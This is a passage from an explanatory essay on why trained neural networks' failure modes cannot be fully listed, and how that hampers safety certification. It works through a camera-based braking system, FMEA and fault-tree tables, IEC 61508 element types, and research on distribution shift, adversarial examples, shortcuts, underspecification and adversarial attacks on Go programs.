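# Why the failure modes of neural networks are poorly understood, and how that limits safety certification

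## What safety certification needs to know about how a component can fail

Safety certification is a formal judgement by a regulator or independent assessor that a machine is safe enough for a stated use. In many industries, a product cannot reach the market, or a plant cannot start up, without it. It normally rests on an account of how each part can fail, how often, and what happens next. For a trained neural network, the technology inside most camera-based recognition, nobody knows how to give such an account and show that it is complete. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC), states the numerical part of the problem: "Currently no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component".

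That sentence alone proves less than it seems to, because ordinary software has no agreed failure probability either, and airliners rely on it. So it matters what certification uses the account of failures for, and what engineers use instead when they cannot write one.

### Some terms

A failure here is an output that does not do what the system needs in that situation, whether or not anything has broken. A seized valve has failed, and so has a program that runs normally but computes the wrong dose. A failure mode is a describable way of failing, such as "stuck open" or "misses people in wheelchairs". A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as a car keeping its speed while someone stands in its path.

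Random hardware failures come from physical wear or damage and can be permanent or temporary. For example, the chip maker Infineon says alpha particles and neutrons can corrupt a stored value until it is rewritten. Nobody can predict when a particular chip will fail this way, but the rate across a million chips is steady enough to state as a number. Systematic failures, the only kind software has, come from the design or, in a neural network, from the training. Every copy has them, and they recur whenever the same conditions do.

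A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. How much evidence it needs depends on the integrity level, a grade of how dependable a safety function must be. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4 (the strictest). Its counterpart for cars, ISO 26262, has grades A to D.

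A neural network is a function with many numerical weights, often millions. For a camera network, the input is the brightness of every pixel. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple step such as replacing negative sums with zero, and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer gives the answer, such as a score for "there is a person in this box". The weights start out random, and a training program adjusts them using a large collection of images that people have labelled by drawing boxes around the pedestrians. The program runs images through the network, measures the error *L* between answer and label, and works out how *L* would change if each weight *w* grew slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces *L*, replacing *w* with *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where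 η sets the size of the step. After very many such steps, the error on the training images is small and the engineers freeze the weights, without anyone having written down what a person looks like.

### A braking system, and the part that is easy to analyse

In a car with automatic emergency braking, for example, a camera sits behind the windscreen and a neural network marks the people in each image. A decision unit works out whether the car is about to hit one of them and, if so, requests a certain brake pressure. The brake controller pumps fluid until a sensor measures that pressure. The maker declares an operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the system may be used: built-up areas, up to 60 km/h, daylight or street lighting, no snow or fog. The two main hazards are that the car brakes too little, or not at all, for a person in its path, and that it brakes hard when nothing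 is in the way and gets hit from behind.

The usual tool for a part like the pressure sensor is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a table that lists the part's failure modes with their causes, effects and controls. The table gives failure rates in FIT (failures per billion operating hours). The figures below are invented, but the format is standard. The main control is a cross-check in which the controller compares the pressure reading with how quickly the car is slowing. If the two disagree, the system switches itself off and warns the driver.

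| Failure mode | Likely cause | Effect on the car | Control | Rate (FIT) | Undetected (FIT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads high | Drift in the sensing element | Controller stops pumping early; brakes too weakly | Cross-check, catches 90% | 20 | 2 |
| Reads low | Drift the other way | Controller pumps too long; brakes too hard | Cross-check, catches 90% | 30 | 3 |
| Stuck | Fault in the output circuit | Too weak or too hard, depending on the value | Cross-check, catches 60% | 20 | 8 |
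| No signal | Broken wire | No pressure feedback | Voltage out of range, catches all | 30 | 0 |

Four rows cover nearly every way a pressure sensor can fail because it outputs a single number, which can be absent, too high, too low or frozen. A real analysis would add a row for slow response and probably one for noise. The rates can also be traced to their sources. Texas Instruments (2022) assigns each row of such a table a share of the chip's overall failure rate, based on transistor count or area. Texas Instruments derives the overall rate starting from published reliability models, which it can compare with its own field returns and accelerated life tests.

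A fault tree works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with a bad outcome at the top, here "the car brakes too weakly although the network has reported a person", and works down to what could cause it. If any one of several causes is enough, the analyst joins them with an OR gate and, if the rates are small, adds them. If two things must coincide, the analyst joins them with an AND gate and multiplies. The row "reads high" enters through an AND gate, since the sensor must read high and the cross-check must miss it, which gives 20 × 10⁻⁹ per hour times 0.1, or 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Suppose half of the undetected stuck readings stick too high, which adds 4 × 10⁻⁹, and the controller's own electronics add 3 × 10⁻⁹. The total is 9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. ISO 26262 proposes a ceiling of 10⁻⁸ per hour for its strictest grade, according to In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques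 for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, so this design just passes. An assessor may well doubt the 90% or the half, and can ask for the test behind either figure.

### The same row for the camera network

| Failure mode | Likely cause | Effect on the car | Control | Rate (FIT) | Undetected (FIT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a person | *empty* | Does not brake | *empty* | *empty* | *empty* |

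The effect is easy to fill in. But even the first cell is weak, because "misses a person" means only that the network failed at its job, as if the sensor's table had a single row that read "wrong". A useful row would specify which people the network misses and in which pictures, such as someone pushing a bicycle or someone half behind a parked van. Engineers can write a great many rows like that, but they can't tell from the network when the list is complete.

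The cause is the entire set of weights acting on that particular image, not a worn-out part. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) lists general sources of error, such as gaps in the training data and mistakes in the labels, but these apply to almost every network and do not identify which images it will get wrong. The control cell is hard to fill because the error is hard to detect. A broken wire produces an impossible voltage, whereas "nobody here" is a valid output and is correct on most stretches of road. A second kind of sensor might reveal the error, but the analyst would then need to know in which situations both would be wrong.

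The remaining item is the failure rate. A rate per hour suits damage that strikes at random times. A network with frozen weights misses a person when it receives certain kinds of image, so its hourly miss rate depends on how often those images occur. To calculate that rate from individual failure modes, an analyst needs to know what the modes are. Engineers can measure an overall miss rate on a set of test images, but this average changes with the mix of images. The chip that runs the network, by contrast, has ordinary failure modes with ordinary rates, and an FMEA covers it as well as it covers any other processor.

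### What the standard charges for an incomplete list

IEC 61508 already has a category for components whose failure modes nobody can fully list. Its hardware part, IEC 61508-2, sorts elements into two types. An element is type A if the failure modes of the element and everything inside it are well defined, engineers can completely determine how it behaves under fault conditions, and dependable failure data support the claimed rates of dangerous failures (Lundteigen and Rausand, *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*). An element that doesn't meet all three conditions is type B. Switches and valves are generally type A. Controllers are usually type B because their complexity and software make it impossible to determine all their failure modes with certainty (Lundteigen, *Functional Safety*, 2026).

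The price of type B depends on the safe failure fraction, the share of failures that are either harmless or caught in time:

SFF = (λ_S + λ_DD) / (λ_S + λ_DD + λ_DU)

Each λ is a failure rate: λ_S for safe failures, λ_DD for dangerous ones that the diagnostics detect, λ_DU for dangerous ones they miss. If all four rows of the pressure sensor's table count as dangerous, 87 of its 100 FIT are detected and the fraction is 87%. The standard then caps the integrity level that a design may claim:

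| Safe failure fraction | Type A, single | Type A, survives one fault | Type B, single | Type B, survives one fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | Not allowed | SIL 1 |
| 60% to 90% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 90% to 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| Above 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |

So for most of the table, a type B component is limited to one integrity level below a type A component with the same fraction, unless the designer adds a second device. Lundteigen works through a shutdown system for a pressure vessel that has to reach SIL 2. The valve can be used alone because it is type A, even though its fraction is only 62%. The pressure transmitter has a higher fraction, 85%, but it is type B, so the system needs two of them.

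The penalty disappears above 99%, which treats very good diagnostics as a substitute for knowing the failure modes. That is a little odd, because the fraction is a share of all failures, and the total for a type B component may omit some of them. Lundteigen and Rausand wonder what the table is based on and whether it gives false comfort, though they end up keeping it as a record of good practice. A manufacturer can also avoid the table by documenting long field experience. Lundteigen cites a suggestion from the certification firm Exida of 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications. A thousand devices would take 3.4 years to collect that much, and a software upgrade during that time can make the data invalid. The rule seems likely to stay, since the summary of significant changes in the third edition of IEC 61508-2 (IEC, 2026) lists none to the two types. The final vote on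 that edition closes on 13 November 2026.

Classifying the camera network as type B and installing two copies is not enough. The two types belong to the part of the standard that deals with random hardware failures. Software and systematic failures have their own requirements, and a system can be rated no higher than the lowest level it reaches in any of these areas. The second copy also has the same weights as the first, so if the first misses a person in an image, the second will miss that person in the same image.

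### How conventional software gets certified anyway

Lundteigen recounts that many engineers in the 1980s doubted that programmable controllers belonged in safety systems. Software was harder to understand than relays, and a fault could stay hidden for years until a rare operating condition triggered it. People now make similar complaints about neural networks. The industry responded by writing rules for how to build a program, rather than listing every way one could fail, and the first edition of IEC 61508 appeared in 1998.

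The approach is called development assurance, and it starts from requirements. One of Lundteigen's examples is "The software shall trip the reactor on high pressure". One level down, the engineers specify that the measurement arrives through the safety input module and that the shutdown logic runs in a particular controller. Below that, they name the transmitter, the input channel and the valve. Each level is more exact than the one above, and somebody checks that the two agree.

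Traceability connects the levels. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, developers of aviation software must connect its behaviour to documented requirements and show by testing that they have met each one. They also test it with invalid inputs and degraded sensor data. Reviewers check the design against the requirements, and the code against both the design and rules of style. IEC 61508 strongly advises against features that are hard to verify, such as recursion and pointers, and from SIL 3 upwards it highly recommends systematic or computer-aided checks on error-prone parts of the language.

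Finally, the team measures structural test coverage by running the tests it derived from the requirements and recording which parts of the code they exercise. The least strict grade requires every statement to run at least once. In aviation, the tests for the strictest grade must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. If no test reaches a piece of code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

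Together these serve much of the purpose of a failure list. If every intended behaviour is written down as a requirement, every piece of code traces to a requirement, and the tests have exercised all of the code, little room remains for unintended behaviour. Some does remain, and the requirements themselves can be wrong. But an assessor can see what the team meant the program to do and look for departures from it.

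Nearly all of this presupposes a written specification. Requirements are themselves a specification, and traceability depends on them. For the camera network, a team can write "detect every person in the car's path", but it cannot write the next level down, the equivalent of naming the transmitter and the valve, because nobody can define a person in terms of pixels. In practice, the training images and their labels serve as the specification at that level. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI, and her first reason is that the data contain the specification only implicitly. The National Academies committee adds that this specification will always be incomplete, since nobody can collect data for every possible input.

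*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), by a working group of the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology, says that safety arguments have traditionally relied on proving that a system behaves deterministically and that this behaviour is safe across all its functions. A network with frozen weights can meet the first requirement, since an engineer can set it up to give the same answer to the same image every time. Meeting the second requires a definition of "safe" against which to judge each answer.

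Two of the practices are still possible without a specification. Reviewers can check the program that runs the network against coding rules, and a tool can measure structural coverage. But this program does essentially the same multiplications and additions for every image, so testing it on one photograph of an empty street can run nearly every statement and produce a high coverage figure.

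## The known ways in which trained networks fail, and how each was found

Engineers cannot fill in the "cause" cell for the camera network, but researchers have been collecting candidate causes since about 2013. Six kinds of failure are now well established, and they recur in networks built by different people for different jobs. A kind is broader than a failure mode. For example, "misses people who are not on a zebra crossing" would be one failure mode of the kind "relies on something that merely tends to accompany a person".

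Nearly all the founding experiments date from before 2025 and used networks that are now obsolete, so the percentages they reported don't describe current networks. The failure mechanisms remain more relevant because they result from training on examples, which is still how engineers build networks that process camera images.

### Distribution shift

Engineers test a network on images held out of training. They usually split one large pool at random, so the test images come from the same cameras, places and years as the training images. A good score then predicts how well the network will do on similar images. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the inputs met in use, such as a new lens, or winter scenes when the training images were filmed in summer. Training reduces the error on images in the pool, but nothing in the procedure controls the error on other images.

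Researchers already knew that networks trained on one collection of photos do worse on another. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether this still happens when the new collection matches the old one as closely as possible. ImageNet is a large set of labelled photos that the field had used to measure its progress for almost ten years. The team assembled 10,000 new test images from the same photo site and about the same period, and paid workers to check the labels in the same way. With that many images, chance moves a score by about one percentage point. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, and the best network went from 83% to 72%.

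Recht and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy to which photos were chosen, rather than to a decade of tuning networks to the old test images. If tuning were the cause, the newest networks, which had been tuned the most, should have dropped the most, but they dropped slightly less than the old ones. For each photo, the researchers knew what share of workers had agreed that it showed the named object. When they chose only the photos with the most agreement, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test. When they matched the photos to the original rate of agreement, it was 12 points lower. All the labels were correct in both cases.

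A year later, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explained most of the drop. Only ten or so workers had rated each photo, so the rates were noisy. The new candidates were also less clear on average than the photos originally selected for ImageNet, so a high rate for a new candidate was more likely to be partly due to luck. Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image and got average agreement of 85% for the old photos and 81% for the new ones. After they corrected for the bias caused by the noisy rates, 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, give or take 1.5.

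About eight points of the drop in accuracy came from the new pictures being harder, so the full drop makes the networks look worse than they are. The result is still a problem for anyone who has to certify a network, because a careful team tried hard to copy the original pictures and did not notice the difference that lowered accuracy.

Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, found that performance falls off gradually as inputs move away from the training data. Engineers therefore can't expect to find a sharp boundary around the operating domain, with the network working inside it and failing outside. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) reports that automatic alarms for unfamiliar inputs catch stark outliers but struggle with subtle changes in how an image was taken, even though those changes can lower accuracy.

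### Adversarial examples

Much smaller differences are enough if somebody chooses them. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that the network gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, produced them by turning training around. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights. They held the weights fixed and adjusted the image. For an image *x* and a wrong label *l*, they looked for the smallest change *r* that makes the network *f* answer *l*:

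minimise ‖*r*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with every pixel of *x* + *r* still a valid brightness

That problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they approximated it. They minimised a weighted sum of the size of *r* and the network's error measured against the wrong label, and adjusted the weighting to find a small change that still produced the wrong answer.

The method worked on every image and every network they tried. For AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, the average change over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. That is less than two of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary photo. In the examples they printed, AlexNet labelled every altered picture "ostrich", whatever it showed.

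Random changes to an image do far less harm than computed ones. On one small network for reading handwritten digits, computed changes averaging 0.058 caused an error on every image, while random noise of size 0.1 caused none. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that this is mainly because networks are close to linear, meaning that they mostly add up weighted inputs. As an invented example, suppose a unit adds up 100,000 pixels, each multiplied by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. Shifting every pixel by 0.005, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, raises each product by only 0.00005 but raises the sum by 5. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel and the sum typically moves by about 0.016. A tester who adds random noise to images is therefore very unlikely to find the harmful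 combination.

Szegedy and colleagues also found that image changes computed to fool one network often fooled another, even one trained on entirely different images. In the digit tests, the multi-layer networks misread between 2% and 48% of the images altered to fool another network. So a second network from a different supplier would catch some of the first one's errors and share others.

By 2023 the examples included traffic scenes. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) show a dashboard picture in which turning one pixel green changes a network's answer from red light to green light. They concede that this example is artificial, but they also mention real cars that misread a speed sign after someone altered the 3 on it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) still called good worst-case performance an unsolved problem, citing failures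 in image classifiers and language models.

The main direct risk to the braking system is sabotage, because someone has to compute the pixel changes deliberately, so the danger depends on whether anyone is likely to try. The finding also matters indirectly for testing, because a correct answer on one image does not guarantee a correct answer on another that looks identical.

### Shortcuts and hidden subgroups

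Training strengthens any pattern that lowers the error on the training images, whether or not it has much to do with the task. If most of the pedestrians in those images are on zebra crossings, white stripes help to predict a person. The test images probably have the same bias, so the test score stays high. People away from crossings form a small subgroup, so the network's poor results on them barely lower the average.

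The best-known case involves pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can kill if untreated. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist on the team reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed showed no drain. He then labelled every pneumothorax image in the test set by whether it showed a drain, and 80% did.

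The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one (guessing gives 0.5). The AUC was 0.87 overall, in line with the published figure. It was 0.94 for patients with drains but only 0.77 for patients without them, who still needed a diagnosis.

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that networks gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains even when the patient had no pneumothorax. Patients with drains may also have had larger air pockets, which are easier to see, but this result suggests that the size of the air pockets is not the whole explanation.

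A network can also do badly on a subgroup without relying on a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues re-examined a network that detects hip fractures with an almost perfect AUC of 0.994. The network found 98% of all fractures but only 90% of the subtle ones, which made up 6% of the cases.

Researchers are still working on the chest drain problem. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses it to test a repair method, with training images in which 75% of pneumothorax cases have a drain. One of its two image collections, CheXpert, does not record drains, so the researchers took drain labels for part of it from earlier work and trained a second network to predict the rest. Missing labels also limit the standard medical check, which compares results across recorded attributes. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* points out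 that this check cannot reveal a subgroup that nobody recorded.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that newer systems, which handle both images and text, also do badly on particular diagnoses despite a respectable average. It cautions that the older results relied on a 112,120-image collection whose labels came from written radiology reports and had not been checked image by image. It therefore repeats its main test on a collection in which a radiologist outlined each pneumothorax.

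### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that identical training can produce networks with different faults. Two networks trained on the same drain-heavy X-rays, for example, might not share a fault. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many networks that score equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data, much as many pairs of numbers solve the equation *x* + *y* = 10. Arbitrary details, such as the random starting weights, determine which network training produces. If the possible networks behave differently on other kinds of input, the team can't tell from the test score which one it has.

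The researchers, most of them at Google, trained 50 copies of a standard image network on ImageNet. The copies had the same design, data and settings, and differed only in the random numbers used in training. The researchers then tested all 50 on ordinary images, on artificially degraded ones, and on a separate set that shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy of the 50 networks | Standard deviation between networks |
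|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The networks' scores differed about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a network's score on ordinary images did little to predict how well it would do on pixelated ones. Even on ordinary images, two networks with nearly the same accuracy gave different answers for 16% of the pictures.

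The degraded images were extreme, and nobody would rely on a network that gets four out of five pictures wrong. D'Amour and colleagues also ran a test closer to real use. They trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera not used in the training data. The copies differed more on the new camera than on the standard test, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The team also tested 30 copies of a larger image network trained on far more data. Those copies were more accurate and more alike, but they still varied several times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones.

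For certification, this means that test evidence applies only to the set of weights that was tested. A replacement pressure sensor of the same model has the same failure modes as the original, but if the carmaker retrains the camera network with a few thousand extra images, the network may miss different people even if its score stays the same.

### Confident wrong answers

All of this would be easier to live with if the network's score dropped whenever it was about to be wrong, since the braking system could then switch to something more cautious. The usual way of computing the score does not guarantee that. The last layer produces a number *z* for each possible answer, and a formula called softmax turns these numbers into scores between 0 and 1:

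*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

If the network's output *z* is 6 for "nobody here" and 1 for "person", softmax gives "nobody here" a score of 0.993. Softmax only compares the answers with each other. It does not measure whether the image resembles anything in the training data, and the scores add up to 1 even for a picture of static. Training also pushes the score for the correct label towards 1 on every training image.

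Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014 that networks give wrong answers to adversarial examples with high confidence. Such errors can also happen without an attacker. In chest X-rays, for example, a drain raises the network's pneumothorax score even when the patient has no pneumothorax.

Engineers can check whether a network's scores are trustworthy on average. A network is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the patients it scores at 0.8 have the disease. But this check covers only the inputs tested. When D'Amour and colleagues plotted calibration for two of their retina networks, the curves were nearly identical for the four familiar camera types and clearly different for the unfamiliar one, so testing only the familiar cameras would not have revealed the difference.

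Researchers still rely on confidence scores, often for good reason. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* kept only the drain labels that its helper network was most confident about. A few confident mistakes do little damage in a research dataset, but if a car's network confidently misses a pedestrian, the car drives as though nobody were there.

### Flipped bits and rounding

Hardware faults affect any program on any chip, so they have nothing to do with what a network has learned, and nobody had to discover them in networks. A computer often stores a weight as 32 binary digits. If a stray particle flips the last digit of a weight of 0.5, the weight changes by about 0.00000006. If it flips the most significant digit of the exponent, the weight becomes roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can swamp the other terms in the layer's sums.

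A flipped bit in a stored weight is the one kind of failure that an engineer can list in a classical failure table. A network with ten million weights of 32 bits each has exactly 320 million possible single-bit flips. Working out how each flip affects each image would be hopeless, but the engineer doesn't need to. Error-correcting memory, or a checksum that the system recomputes at intervals, detects an altered weight whether or not it would have made the car miss a person. The engineer can fill in the table's remaining column from the chip's failure rate.

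Numerical faults can come from rounding. To fit a network onto a small chip in a car, engineers often round the weights so that they can be stored with fewer digits. They know exactly which weights they have rounded and by how much. To find out whether the rounding matters, they compare the answers of the original and rounded networks on the same images, which tests the effect only on the images they have. Every car gets the same rounding, so the failures it causes are systematic, like every other kind described here except those caused by flipped digits.

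### A Go program stronger than any human, and how to beat it

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program then looks ahead. The number of "visits" measures how much the program searches for each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

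Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They could not see KataGo's weights, but they could query its network for its response to any position. Their first opponent won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. They then added a hand-written rule to KataGo to prevent this and trained a second opponent. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and fail to defend it, then captured the entire ring. The second opponent won 1,007 of 1,052 games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 search visits per move, and 72% of games against the unpatched version at ten million.

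The opponent that beats KataGo is bad at Go and loses to amateurs. Its strategy is simple enough for a human expert to learn and use without a computer. The strategy also works against other programs, and the research website *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five. One of them, ELF OpenGo, had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs, and none of them held.

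KataGo's developer had tried the simplest defence, adding hand-written ring positions to the training games from December 2022 onwards. KataGo then learned to defend well against the original opponent. But when the researchers trained that opponent further, it won 65% of games against the network of December 2023 at 4,096 visits, and 27% at 65,536 visits according to *Beyond the Board*, a shorter account of the work. The developer then added examples of the new attack, but another round of training produced an opponent that won 56% at 65,536 visits against the network of May 2024. The researchers also found an unrelated weakness in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

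Next, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which the attacker and the defender took turns improving. The final defender beat nearly every attack it had faced before. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits, again by capturing a ring. The third repair replaced the type of network all these programs shared with a vision transformer, but the ring attack beat that too. Human players find the variants of the attack subtly different and about equally easy to handle. The defenders learned to handle the variants they had faced, but this ability did not carry over smoothly to new ones.

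The comparison with a car is imperfect, because KataGo lost to somebody who had searched for a way to beat it, and a car on the street faces no such opponent. But Go has fixed rules and a small set of legal moves, and by 2023 everyone knew exactly which weakness to fix, so a lasting repair should have been relatively easy. KataGo's record against strong players also showed no sign of the weakness.

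### Who found these failures

None of the failures that come from training was found by the kind of analysis that produced the pressure sensor's table. In several cases, the people who found the failure had not built the network. The Berkeley team that collected the new ImageNet photos downloaded networks that other groups had published. The radiologist was examining a chest X-ray network that another researcher had rebuilt from a paper, and nothing suggests that he was looking for drains when he started. Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples in a paper whose other half is about what the individual units of a network respond to. Underspecification is the exception, because Google researchers deliberately tested networks of a kind that Google was developing for clinics.

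The discoveries also came late. Image networks had been competing on ImageNet for years when the new photos appeared, and people were already playing against KataGo. A careful list of failure kinds from 2012 would have left out adversarial examples, and one from 2018 would probably have treated all copies of a network as interchangeable. Current lists include what people have learned since. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023), for example, lists fourteen concerns. But these lists were compiled with no better way of knowing what was still missing.

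We can't conclude from these cases that many more kinds of failure remain undiscovered. The cases are famous because they were surprises, and there is no comparable record of searches that found nothing. The newest of the six kinds dates from 2020, and the 2022 Go strategy is an adversarial example on a game board. Researchers may have found most of the general kinds by now. Or they may be classifying each new failure as one of the existing kinds, in which case the list would stop growing even if new failures kept appearing.

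Even a complete list of failure types would leave most of the work of finding failures in a particular network undone. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer network that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. An engineer who knows all about shortcuts still has to discover the ink in one collection of images, the drain in another, and, for the camera network, whatever usually appears next to a person in street scenes.

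## Why no list of failure modes can be shown to be complete

An engineer could keep searching and add a row to the camera network's table for every failure she finds, but she would have difficulty justifying a decision to stop. An assessor accepts four rows for the pressure sensor because there is a reason to think that no important row is missing, and the camera network's table would need a similar reason.

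A list of failure modes may be complete even though nobody can show that it is. A list of 300 failures might happen to include every one that matters for safety, but an engineer couldn't tell it apart from a list of 300 that leaves out a fatal one.

Completeness can be written as a formula. Let *X* be all the images the camera could deliver within the operating domain, *f*(*x*) the network's output for image *x*, and *S*(*x*) the outputs that would be acceptable for that image. The failures are then the set

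*F* = { *x* in *X* : *f*(*x*) is not in *S*(*x*) }

Each failure mode *M* covers a group of images, such as those with a wheelchair user in the car's path. Leaving aside failures that don't matter for safety, a list of *k* modes is complete if every failure belongs to at least one of them:

*F* ⊆ *M*₁ ∪ *M*₂ ∪ … ∪ *M*ₖ

To check this, the engineer has to understand *f*, know *S* and know what *X* contains. She has trouble with all three, though not equally.

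### A weight has no failure mode of its own

FMEA works through a component part by part, and the smallest parts of a network are its weights. Suppose one unit multiplies an input *x* by a weight *w* and replaces a negative result with zero, and the next layer multiplies the result by a weight *a*. The unit contributes *a* · max(0, *w·x*). Doubling *w* and halving *a* leaves this contribution unchanged for every *x*. An analyst therefore can't judge whether *w* is too high without looking at *a*, and in a real network at thousands of other weights as well. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their weights, also leaves the network's output unchanged, and a layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orderings.

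In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003), Kurd and Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, complained that typical networks scatter what they do across their weights in a way nobody can follow. The York group still later listed a faulty weight as a possible fault, defining it as one whose value makes the network's output hazardous. An analyst can't find that fault by inspecting the weight, because the definition depends on what the whole network does.

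But an FMEA can treat the whole network as one part, just as it treats a pressure sensor as one part rather than listing the failure modes of each grain of metal. The network's failure modes are then missing a person, reporting a person who isn't there, putting the box in the wrong place, and answering too late. Kurd and Kelly describe two established methods that work this way. In one, the analyst takes each function of a system and works out what follows if it is absent or wrong. In the other, the analyst uses a set of guide words to think of variations. For the camera network, either method would produce a short list of effects that the rest of the car has to handle, but wouldn't identify which images cause them.

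Researchers may also learn to read trained networks well enough to find meaningful parts. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, estimated how much that would help by calculating what share of the verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends for software would still apply if engineers could not read the network, or if they had no specification. They gave highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones and averaged the results over the standard's four grades.

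| Situation | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Specification exists, network unreadable | 26% | 97% |
| Network readable, no specification | 50% | 52% |

If the network were readable, engineers could use inspections and walkthroughs again, but half of the methods would still be unusable because there is no specification. The camera network is unreadable and also lacks a specification, a combination the two researchers did not score. Their percentages also measure how much of the standard's procedure can still be applied, which is different from how much safety remains.

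### Nobody can write down every right answer

Nobody can define a person in pixels, and a definition in words would have gaps too. Salay and Czarnecki cite evidence that rules can capture human categories such as "pedestrian" only in part, and that people also need examples. For the braking system, a child in a pushchair and a cyclist who has just fallen off presumably count as people, while a reflection in a shop window and a life-size photograph on a bus shelter do not. The engineer can decide each case when somebody raises it, but her written rules will cover only those cases.

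The training images can't replace a written requirement. A requirement such as "report the pressure to within 2%" defines the correct output for infinitely many cases, whereas a labelled photograph defines it for only one.

*S* arguably exists in people's heads, because almost anyone can look at a street photograph and point to the pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki partly agree, noting that a person walking through the logic of a readable pedestrian detector could spot bad logic without a specification, since everyone is an expert on pedestrians. This knowledge also makes testing possible. But people can supply *S* only one image at a time, and a claim of completeness covers images that nobody has looked at.

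Some networks do much better on this point. *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, by Nabney, Paven and colleagues, describes an engine controller examined in a joint project of Aston University and the assessment company Lloyd's Register. Such controllers look up the ignition timing and the amount of fuel in tables, using measurements such as load, speed and engine temperature. Engineers typically divide each measurement into 16 bands, fill in some of the cells by experiment and interpolate between them. The developers wanted a neural network to replace the interpolation. The best setting is still a compromise between performance, emissions, economy and how the car drives, but an engineer can state a sensible range for every input and a limit for every output. She can also state the range of every pixel for the camera network, but she learns nothing useful from it.

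### The street is not a closed set of situations

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image networks, has 150,528 brightness values, three for each pixel. Each value can take 256 levels, so there are 256¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸, or about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁰, possible images.

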